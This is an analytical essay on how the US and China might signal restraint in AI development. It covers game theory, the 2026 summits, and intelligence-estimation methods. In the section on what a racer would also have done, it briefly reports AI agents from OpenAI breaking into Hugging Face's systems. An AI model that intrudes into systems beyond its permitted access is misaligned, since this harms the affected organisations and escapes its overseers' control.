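| **1** | 2.67 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| **3** | 4.67 | 5.00 | 3.67 | 6.00 |

When the stakes are the same in both rounds, a racer that races at once has a one-in-three chance of getting 3 and then 1, and otherwise gets 1 twice, for an average total of 2.67. If it pretends to be peaceful, it has a one-in-three chance of getting 2 and then 3, and otherwise gets 0 and then 1, for an average total of 2.33. The racer does better by racing at once, so holding back is convincing evidence that a state is a restrainer. If the first round's stakes are 0.3 times the second's, the racer loses little by pretending, so it pretends. If they are 3 times the second's, even a restrainer finds it too dangerous to hold back in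 the first round. In this example, the signal works when the first round's stakes are between about 0.67 and 2 times the second's.

As in the earlier game, a racer that knew it faced a restrainer would pretend to be one too, even if the two rounds had equal stakes. The risk of losing the first round to another racer deters a racer that is unsure. The more confident each side is that the other is a restrainer, the higher the stakes of the first round must therefore be. If each side saw an even chance that the other was a restrainer, the first round would have to matter at least as much as the second.

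Some scholars, including Montgomery, doubt that such a middle range often exists in practice. Kydd answers that a suitable step always exists, and that it only needs to be smaller when the two sides trust each other less.

### The signalling experiment

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's theory on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, at Purdue University. In each game, a computer paired two players at random and privately told each whether they were "benign" or "hostile". The payoffs had the same proportions as the restrainer's and the racer's above, with a top prize of $1 in the second round. Players knew the odds that their partner was benign (one third, one half or two thirds) and how much the first round was worth, from 0.2 to 2 times the second. After the first round, they saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type for a 50-cent prize and stated how sure they were, then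 played the second round. The 18 sessions produced 8,046 observations.

The players' behaviour changed in the direction the theory predicted. When the first round was worth least, benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative opening moves. When it was worth most, they made nearly 85%, and seeing such a move increased the other player's trust by more. Pairs of benign players cooperated most in the second round when the first had been worth a moderate amount.

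Benign pairs cooperated far less than the theory predicts. The theory implies that they should always cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust (the chance that a partner is benign) and stakes. The rate peaked at just over 40% when Yoder and Haynes averaged over all three levels of trust, and at 54% when the chance of a benign partner was two thirds. When the chance was one third, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time even at middling stakes. Kydd had expected prior trust to make little difference to whether peaceful states could reassure each other, but here it made a large difference.

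This caution cost the players money. With high trust and a first round worth 0.6 times as much as the second, cooperating first earned an average of $0.91 and refusing earned $0.65. Yet benign players refused 43.4% of the time when cooperating first was the better choice, given how others actually played. Those who refused identified their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated, and their trust rose less after a partner's friendly move.

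Yoder and Haynes conclude that some people habitually assume the worst, but that rivalry doesn't force everyone to. Reassurance may therefore depend on who is in office. They think officials might reason better than students, but committees are slow to revise a first impression. Unlike governments, the players also knew the exact odds and payoffs, and each could see for certain what the other had done. But governments can repeat a gesture many times, while the players had only one chance.

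### Four possible signals of restraint in AI

A government that slows its AI programme has to prove it, and doing so may itself harm its interests. In the example with equal stakes, a restrainer gains only 0.33 by holding back first. If inspectors would steal secrets worth more than that to the restrainer, it would refuse inspection and race. The best form of checking therefore harms an honest state as little as possible while still catching a dishonest one.

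| Signal | What a racer would give up | What the rival could check | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opening large data centres to inspection** | The ability to train models in secret | Chips and electricity use, but not purpose | Model weights, weak points of the site |
| **Limiting the size of training runs** | A main route to stronger models, if it has the chips | Little without records from the chips | Training methods and data |
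| **Publishing safety tests** | Little | Tests of models it can obtain | How capable the best models are |
| **Keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions** | Almost nothing | Very little | Nuclear command systems |

Inspectors in a data centre could count the chips and compare the total with the electricity bill. Vaynman and Volpe argued in 2025 that to learn what the chips were for, inspectors would have to look into military and economic secrets. Inspectors would also learn where the power lines and cooling systems were, which would be useful to a government planning sabotage. American companies, which guard their model weights closely, have more to lose from theft than the several leading Chinese companies that publish theirs.

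A state that is racing could open nine sites to inspectors and hide a tenth, so inspection works only if the inspectors know roughly how many chips the country has. Washington can count the chips it has licensed for sale to China, but not smuggled ones, and Huawei's output is harder to estimate. China would have the same difficulty counting American chips.

Accepting inspection would still be strong evidence of restraint. Suppose a restrainer would accept it with probability 0.5 and a racer with probability 0.1. Acceptance would lower A's estimate that B is a racer from 66% to 28%. Refusal would raise it only to 78%, because restrainers also have secrets to protect.

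A limit on training runs would be closer to what a racing state cares about. It would have to be set as a number of operations, the individual calculations that a chip performs. If the limit were 10²⁶ and each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would reach it in 29 days and a million chips in about three. An inspector who came once a month could miss the faster run entirely.

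A state could let inspectors check what its chips have been used to train. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the whole training run, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the results matched the fingerprints. They would have to do this on computers that both sides trusted, since the record contains the developer's data and methods.

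The same limit would also restrict American laboratories more than Chinese ones, because the American laboratories have far more computing power. A racer in Beijing would lose nothing by promising to stay under a limit that Chinese companies could not reach anyway. The same promise from the United States would be much more informative. Limits also become less effective as developers learn to do more with less computing power, as DeepSeek did with R1, and a racer that was good at this might welcome a limit that held back its rival.

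Publishing safety tests is weak evidence that a state is holding back. It takes little effort, and companies that sell AI often do it to reassure customers, so companies in a state that is racing would probably do it too. A rival can repeat the tests on a model whose weights are public, but not on one that a laboratory uses only internally. Tests also measure what a model can do, and a government that learns its rival is close behind may cut corners on safety. Publishing tests of unreleased models would be stronger evidence, but it would give a racing rival the information it most wants.

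Presidents Xi and Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should always control nuclear weapons. Even a state racing to lead in AI has no reason to want a machine to launch missiles, so it could accept this without slowing its AI programme. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks that the sensitivity of nuclear weapons makes openness about them unlikely soon, and that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He suggests breaking nuclear decisions into steps, finding the risks in each and agreeing on red lines. This could prevent an accident but would reveal almost nothing about either country's wider aims for AI.

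### The Washington summit

For more than two years after a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the American and Chinese governments held no official dialogue on AI. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) recounts how tensions rose during that time. After the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong new model, American officials accused Chinese firms of copying American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the idea of sanctions. A Chinese government database listed a "backdoor" in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. Xiao, a scholar at a Chinese state university, feared a cycle of escalation. She also criticised Beijing for not having published a clear agenda of its own.

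Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, and Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's list of results, which People's Daily published as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced both in nearly the same words. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* adds that both governments promised to work faster on military crisis communications.

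The White House and Chinese accounts differ on what to call the technology. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese list omits this and refers to AI throughout. The Trump administration uses the phrase for AI in general. A Chinese analyst who didn't know this might read about a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and conclude that Washington expected to build a superintelligence soon.

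The United States and China agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence", but neither government defined what would count as an incident. It was also unclear what each would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), and EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel between them (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

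### The Shenzhen summit

On 10 November Bessent described a fuller agenda. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, and said the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments' accounts agree less closely than they had in September:

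| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Military AI** | Humans must be involved in any military decision that uses AI | No agreement mentioned |
| **Human control in general** | Part of the military agreement | Xi called for AI to remain always under human control |
| **Next steps** | Human involvement and other safeguards | More communication on AI security risks |

The American account of the Trump-Xi meeting comes from an interview with Bessent, covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account comes from Xinhua's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026). Other coverage, including BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), reported a deal on guardrails, but Xinhua's report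 did not mention one. On the day of the meeting, Euronews contrasted the two leaders' positions in its headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Bessent could still be right despite Xinhua's silence. Beijing may prefer not to discuss its armed forces in public, or the leaders may have spoken only in general terms. But a government can more easily drop a pledge that it never published. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

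The American and Chinese accounts had also differed after the Beijing summit in May. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, the White House named rare earths as a concern and China's main statement did not.

In September, Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said the military agreement was unrelated to this competition. Chinese officials who already believed Washington wanted to hold China back had little reason to see the two as separate.

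### The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue

Unofficial talks continued after the official ones stopped. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held 14 rounds of discussion on AI and security since October 2019. Diplomats call such meetings Track 2 because scholars and retired officials take part and what they say does not bind their governments.

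The two institutions have also produced three reports on AI terms. If Chinese and American experts agree on what each side means by a word, analysts are less likely to mistake an ordinary plan for an alarming one, a risk that arose when American analysts had to decide whether 通用人工智能 meant AGI or general-purpose AI. A shared glossary cannot show that either government is holding back, though. Nobody has shown how many officials use the glossary, and the White House chose "super intelligence" as its name for AI after seven years of these talks.

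A government risks little by taking part in the talks, since it commits to nothing and may learn something about its rival. Scholars can risk more, and Xiao says they need to be able to attend without worrying that it will make their later travel or academic exchanges harder. Sun would use the talks to prepare official agreements, for example by discussing which other strategic weapons should come under the rule on human control.

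### What a racer would also have done

A state racing to lead in AI could have agreed to everything the two governments announced in 2026. A dialogue would let it learn about its rival while it went on building. Exchanging testing methods would help it make its own models more reliable. Keeping military decisions under human control would not slow its research. Xi had already called for AI to stay under human control in a speech in Shanghai in July, so Washington learned little when he repeated this in November.

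A state that is racing might want the incident channel more than one that is holding back, because a state that cuts corners has more accidents to explain. The channel is still worth having. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company, and Xiao reports that a Chinese model helped to contain them. If the agents had broken into a Chinese bank, Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether the United States had attacked it. An attacker would also call the break-in an accident, so Washington would probably have to support its claim with records of what the agents had done, which would expose some of OpenAI's methods.

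None of the announced agreements limits a training run or opens a data centre to inspection. The best evidence of restraint that autumn may be China's small number of orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it could buy under licence. Bessent reported the low orders, but neither government offered them as a signal. We would expect a government that thought the race was nearly over to buy every chip it could. If the chance of China leaving the chips unbought is 30% when it is racing and 50% when it is focused on spreading AI, the news would lower an estimated 30% chance that China is racing to about 20%.

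Other explanations weaken this evidence. Bessent attributed the low orders to China's efforts to build its own chips, but a state racing for AI would also build its own if it feared another American ban. He also had an interest in showing that the administration's chip policy was working. Chinese companies could also have been renting better chips abroad, through the data centres that Washington had just moved to restrict.

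## How analysts can work with uncertainty about intent

Evidence such as China's small orders for the H200 can shift an estimate of China's aims but cannot settle what they are, and a government still has to choose a policy. Its analysts can focus on the worst the rival could do (capability-based assessment) or try to judge what the rival wants (intent-based assessment).

### Planning for the worst

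The best argument for capability-based assessment is that power stations, chip factories and trained engineers take years to acquire, while a leader can change aims in a day. A government that waits for proof of hostile intent may have no time left to respond.

Estimates of intent have also failed badly. In the autumn of 1973, Israeli intelligence analysts watched Egypt and Syria mass troops near the front lines. They judged war unlikely because they believed Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. The analysts had good information about the troops, but they relied on a wrong theory about when the two governments would go to war.

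JISS, an Israeli think tank, recommends that analysts give the most weight to actions that limit a rival's own later options, such as deployments it cannot reverse and equipment it must order years ahead, and the least weight to speeches. If preparations grow while speeches stay calm, analysts should have to explain, in terms that others can check, why the worst case has not become more likely.

Chorev and Predd (2025) point out in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that leaders seldom choose their crises. The attacks of September 2001 overturned George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended President Biden's hope of a stable relationship with Moscow. These examples are a good reason to prepare for bad outcomes, but a government can prepare for them without concluding that its rival intends them.

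Scobell and He (2026), in *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong*, warn that if Washington infers China's aims from its capabilities and assumes the worst, it risks bringing about the hostility it fears. They trace this habit partly to net assessment, a Pentagon method of comparing military balances that favours things analysts can count.

Scobell and He's two main examples show errors in opposite directions. In April 2025 the Trump administration put tariffs of 125% on Chinese goods and expected China to give in because it depends on exports. China answered with its own tariffs and limits on rare earths because its leaders thought looking weak at home would be worse than the economic damage. On Taiwan, Scobell and He think Americans overestimate Beijing's readiness to invade. In their view, Beijing prefers pressure short of war and would be more likely to attack if it decided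 that pressure had failed.

Scobell and He recommend asking what Beijing most wants to protect, what it thinks threatens this, and how it usually responds. Analysts can compare what officials tell foreigners with what they tell the Communist Party. Scobell and He conclude that Beijing puts Party rule first and sees the United States as the main danger to it. These priorities and fears explain its response to the tariffs well. Their reading of Beijing's intentions toward Taiwan is harder to check, because a government preparing an invasion would also publish documents about peaceful reunification. Scobell and He also accept that China's ambitions might grow if it gained the island.

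### What leaders and agencies look at

Governments do not usually choose between these approaches deliberately. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Keren Yarhi-Milo (2013) studied how British officials judged Nazi Germany and how the Carter and second Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union, using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. Intelligence agencies inferred intentions mainly from weapons, which they had the staff and methods to count. Political leaders relied on their existing beliefs and their impressions of the other side's leaders. Her book *Knowing the Adversary* develops the same argument.

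Counting weapons did not always lead to alarm. In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, and they assumed it would not risk a war with Britain until it was ready. War came in September 1939. Their estimate depended on a guess about how cautious Hitler would be, even though it seemed to concern only capability.

American analysts reasoned in a circle when they used assumptions about Soviet intentions to predict how many weapons Moscow would build, then used the predicted weapons as evidence of those intentions. An analyst could make the same mistake with China by assuming that it wants AGI, forecasting the data centres it would need, and citing the forecast as evidence that it wants AGI.

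Some leaders kept their view of an adversary despite new evidence. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, did not change his view of Soviet aims when Mikhail Gorbachev made costly concessions. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, kept a milder view of those aims even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Reagan did change his mind, and his private meetings with Gorbachev helped convince him that the concessions were sincere. But personal impressions can also mislead, as Neville Chamberlain's impressions of Hitler did.

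Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish who had judged the adversary correctly, so her work cannot show whether leaders or agencies used better evidence. Her work does suggest that an agency's estimate may count for little with a president who knows the other leader. Stansfield Turner, Carter's intelligence chief, said he had to allow that Carter might understand the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev better than he did, because Carter had met Brezhnev. President Trump, who met Xi in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026, may also trust his own impressions.

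### Numbers in place of words

An estimate can also fail because its readers misunderstand it. In 1951 American intelligence reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who helped to write the report and later ran the CIA's office for national estimates, recalled in 1964 that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. A State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent's colleagues had all agreed to the wording, but when he asked them what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20.

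Kent proposed fixed probability ranges for such phrases, and American agencies now have them. After the failures over Iraq and the September 2001 attacks, as Belfer Center (2024) recounts, Congress required intelligence agencies to meet common standards of analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) set these out in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive analysts call ICD 203. It defines "likely", for example, as 55–80%. Analysts must state their confidence separately, since two people may both say 40% when one has ten good sources and the other is guessing.

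Exact figures are better still when analysts can justify them. In a 2018 study of more than 880,000 forecasts of world events, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues found that rounding forecasts to broad bands like those in ICD 203 made them less accurate, and that the best forecasters lost the most accuracy.

A probability assigned to a rival's intent is harder to score than those forecasts were, and officials may mistake it for a measurement. It is still useful because two analysts who say 30% and 60% know they disagree and can look for the reason, whereas two who both write "a real possibility" may never notice a disagreement.

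### Competing hypotheses and the tests of the method

Richards Heuer, who described mirror imaging, also designed the best-known method for weighing rival explanations. In his analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), analysts draw a grid with the possible explanations along the top and the evidence down the side. They rate how well each item fits each explanation, discard items that fit all of them equally, and prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it. Heuer wanted to counter confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and trusting evidence for what one already believes.

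The grid makes analysts ask how well the evidence would fit if the favoured explanation were wrong, a question many of them skipped when assessing Iraq's aluminium tubes. But its scoring ignores supporting evidence. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example with five items of evidence. Four strongly support explanation A and one strongly contradicts it, so A scores −2. One item mildly supports explanation B, one mildly contradicts it and three have no bearing on it, so B scores −1 and ranks higher.

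The method also discards weak evidence. For example, most analysts would call State B's data centres consistent with both a racer and a restrainer and cross them out. Several independent signs this weak can add up to strong evidence, but analysts would cross out each one, leaving the grid unchanged.

Mandel and colleagues tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom had just been trained in it. The analysts had to estimate how likely a captured man was to belong to each of four invented tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits were in each, so the correct probabilities could be calculated. They were 46%, 31%, 15% and 8%. On average, the trained analysts' estimates were off by 26 percentage points and the others' by 21, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

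Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, looked at how the same analysts had worked:

| | Trained in the method | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| **Chose the right tribe** | 36% | 33% |
| **Took account of the tribes' sizes** | 12% | 52% |
| **Took account of which traits were most telling** | 80% | 32% |
| **Counted only supporting evidence** | 1 of 25 | 4 of 20 |

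The last row is the most relevant to confirmation bias. Few analysts in either group showed this form of the bias, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Most weighed evidence both for and against, including 19 of the 25 trained analysts, who were supposed to count only the evidence against. An earlier test on 24 people found that the method reduced confirmation bias only in those with no experience of analysis.

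Training helped analysts recognise which evidence was useful, but it did not improve their answers. Most also ignored the tribes' sizes, which is like ignoring how likely a rival was to be a racer before the latest evidence arrived. Dhami and colleagues expect the method to do even worse on real problems, which are messier. They may be wrong, because the experiment supplied all four explanations, while real analysts have to think of their own. A grid with an empty column might have prompted someone to ask what else could explain Iraq's behaviour, though nobody has shown that it would.

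Simple arithmetic helped more than the method. The man could belong to only one tribe, but the untrained analysts' four probabilities added up to 154% on average and the trained analysts' to 177%. Mandel and colleagues corrected each set so that it added up to 100%. For example, probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, so each would be lowered by five points. This correction cut the average error by 35%, and averaging all 50 corrected sets increased the reduction to 61%. Most of the gain from averaging came from the first two or three analysts.

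An agency could easily average its analysts' estimates of China's aims, but averaging cancels only the errors that differ from one analyst to the next. If every analyst in State A thinks a peaceful rival would build data centres with probability 0.2, the average will also be 0.2, even if that figure is wrong.

### Choosing signs in advance

Analysts can guard against reading new evidence to suit their theory by deciding beforehand what would change their minds, but this is difficult to do well. In the last step of Heuer's method, analysts list signs to watch for, and 18 of the 25 trained analysts in the British experiment did so. Of their 68 signs, 22 would have supported the analyst's conclusion, 19 would have counted against it, and 27 could have done either, depending on the circumstances.

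A useful sign is one that a racing government would show much more often than a government with other aims. Suppose analysts put the chance that China is racing at 30%, and write down three signs to look for over the next year, with invented probabilities:

| Sign | If racing | If spreading AI | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Beijing orders companies to pool their chips** | 0.5 | 0.05 | 81% | 18% |
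| **Beijing stops companies publishing their best models** | 0.7 | 0.3 | 50% | 16% |
| **A senior official talks about AGI** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 33% | 18% |

Speeches about AGI would attract the most attention in Washington but give analysts the least information. The last column matters as much as the one before it, because analysts should lower their estimate when a sign fails to appear by its deadline. The KGB's list of signs of nuclear attack had no such column. Analysts also have to keep their own list secret, or a racing government will avoid showing the signs on it.

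### Imagining that the estimate has failed

Analysts can also imagine that some years have passed and their estimate has proved wrong, then ask why. Planners call this a premortem, and Abbe recommends it to American security officials. *The premortem* describes a 2010 experiment in which 178 students assessed a plan for responding to a swine flu outbreak. Those who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed its pros and cons.

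A team that thinks China is not racing could imagine learning in 2029 that China had been. Its members might conclude that they had trusted published budgets or had never looked at military laboratories. A team that thinks China is racing could imagine learning that it had not been, and might conclude that they had counted one translation many times as separate evidence. Each team can then check whether it is making those mistakes now.

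The students' confidence fell, but that does not mean their judgement improved. As Jervis argued, analysts should have been less confident about Iraq in 2002. But Mandel and colleagues cite research in which intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were too cautious, and became more accurate when researchers made them more extreme. A premortem would make such analysts' forecasts less accurate, unless they used it to find evidence and not just to lower their confidence.

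### Deciding without settling intent

A government can often choose well while its analysts still disagree, if it works out what each mistake would cost. Suppose it has three options. It can race, it can hold back, or it can hedge, which here means preparing power supplies, security and research so that it could speed up quickly. The numbers below are invented losses, so lower is better:

| | Rival is racing | Rival is not racing |
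|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 2 | 6 |
| **Hedge** | 4 | 2 |
| **Restrain** | 10 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the rival is racing. If the government races, its expected loss is 2p + 6(1 − p), or 6 − 4p. The expected loss is 2 + 2p from hedging and 10p from restraint. Restraint is better than hedging when 10p is less than 2 + 2p, or when p is below 25%. Racing is better than hedging when 6 − 4p is less than 2 + 2p, or when p is above 67%. Between those figures, the government should hedge.

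At 40%, for example, racing has an expected loss of 4.4, restraint 4.0 and hedging 2.8. Two analysts who estimate 30% and 60% don't need to settle their disagreement, because hedging is the best choice at both figures. In the data-centre example, State A's mistake about peaceful states raised its estimate from 39% to 66% and started a race. With these losses, A would hedge at both estimates, though only narrowly at 66%.

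The cutoffs also show where vague language does harm. The bands in ICD 203 would lead to these choices:

| Phrase | Meaning in ICD 203 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Almost no chance** | 1–5% | Restrain |
| **Very unlikely** | 5–20% | Restrain |
| **Unlikely** | 20–45% | Restrain or hedge |
| **Roughly even chance** | 45–55% | Hedge |
| **Likely** | 55–80% | Hedge or race |
| **Very likely** | 80–95% | Race |
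| **Almost certain** | 95–99% | Race |

An official who reads that China is "likely" to be racing cannot tell from that word whether to hedge or race. Analysts who know the probabilities at which the best policy changes can say whether their estimate falls above or below them.

Assuming the worst about a rival can lead to a different choice than guarding against the worst outcome. A government that assumed its rival was racing would race, but one that did not know what its rival was doing and wanted only to limit its largest possible loss would hedge. It could lose at most 4 by hedging, compared with 6 by racing and 10 by showing restraint.

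The best choice depends on the losses assumed. If the loss from falling behind a racing rival were 50 instead of 10, as General Groves might have said of Germany, restraint would be best only when the chance that the rival is racing is below about 4%. If the loss from racing against a peaceful rival were 12 instead of 6, because a hurried project might lose control of its AI, racing would be best only when that chance is above 83%. If hedging alarms a peaceful rival, so that the loss from hedging is 4 whether or not the rival is racing, the range in which hedging is best shrinks to between 40% and 50%. People who agree about China's intentions may therefore disagree about policy because they assume different losses.

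If a government races and frightens a peaceful rival into racing too, an official who checks the result against the table will find the loss of 2 in the first column and conclude that racing was right. The true loss is 6, because it includes the harm of provoking the rival. This is the self-fulfilling prophecy that Scobell and He describe, and a government can avoid it only by recording what it believed about the rival before it acted.

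Better information is worth getting when it could change the choice. If a government sees a 40% chance that its rival is racing, hedging has an expected loss of 2.8. With perfect knowledge, the government would race if the rival was racing and restrain if it was not, for an expected loss of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0, or 0.8. Perfect knowledge would therefore reduce the expected loss by 2. Real evidence would reduce it by less. For example, a sign that 80% of racers and 20% of peaceful rivals would show lowers the expected loss only to about 2.2. A report that raises the estimate from 40% to 50% has no value for this decision, because the government would hedge either way.

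### Planning for several futures

Analysts face other uncertainties besides intent. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman pose three questions. They ask whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence or level off, whether rivals will find breakthroughs easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Two answers to each question make eight possible worlds.

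The best policy in one scenario can be wasteful or dangerous in another. If superintelligence is possible, AI is hard to copy and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman think the United States might need a new Manhattan Project. If China is not racing, they think Washington could slow down on its own to let safety work catch up, though they expect Beijing to start racing almost immediately if America reached superintelligence. If AI levels off and is easy to copy, spreading American systems abroad matters more than building the most advanced ones.

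Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the most likely of eight possible worlds and test each policy against it. They should then ask which policies would also work in the other worlds, which they could reverse, and which would do damage if they had guessed wrong. Protecting model weights from theft, for example, makes sense in most of the eight worlds. Selling advanced chips to China is hard to reverse, because a government can cancel an export licence but cannot recall chips already sold. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs of change and revise the odds of each world.

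Starting from a most likely world is risky because people who plan around a single scenario tend to anchor on it and never properly reconsider their first estimate (Brookings 2020). Sullivan and Feldman also treat a continuing American lead over China as part of success in every world. Beijing treated the 2022 chip controls, which served the same aim, as an attempt to hold China back, so a plan built on that aim may push China towards racing. Sullivan and Feldman accept that American policy can influence whether China races, but their eight worlds do not show which policies would make racing more likely.

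### Rules for using AI tools

Language models can help with most of this work, and official guidance already covers some of the risks. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also known as ICD 505, directs American intelligence agencies to reduce unintended bias in their AI systems. For bias in analysis, it refers them to ICD 203, so an estimate that relies on a language model must meet the same standards as any other. The agencies' *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* adds questions about testing, record-keeping and human responsibility.

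None of this guidance deals specifically with a rival's intentions, but analysts can apply it to them:

- Name the model and its version. According to Pangea Research, a December 2024 revision of the American rules on citing public information set requirements for citing AI for the first time. If two agencies find that they asked the same model, they can count its answer once.
- Keep evidence apart from judgement, as ICD 203 requires. A Chinese budget that a model has found is evidence once an analyst has read it. The model's opinion that China is racing is not new evidence.
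- Ask about each explanation in turn. ICD 203 calls for analysis of alternatives, and a model can list ordinary reasons for a purchase faster than a person can. Analysts still have to check whether those reasons fit the facts.
- Test the model on the task before relying on it, and again when the developer updates it. Changing only the name of the country in a question is a cheap test for the bias that researchers have found in several models.
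- Make a named person responsible for the estimate. That person should write down a probability before seeing the model's answer, and explain any change afterwards by pointing to a fact that the model supplied.
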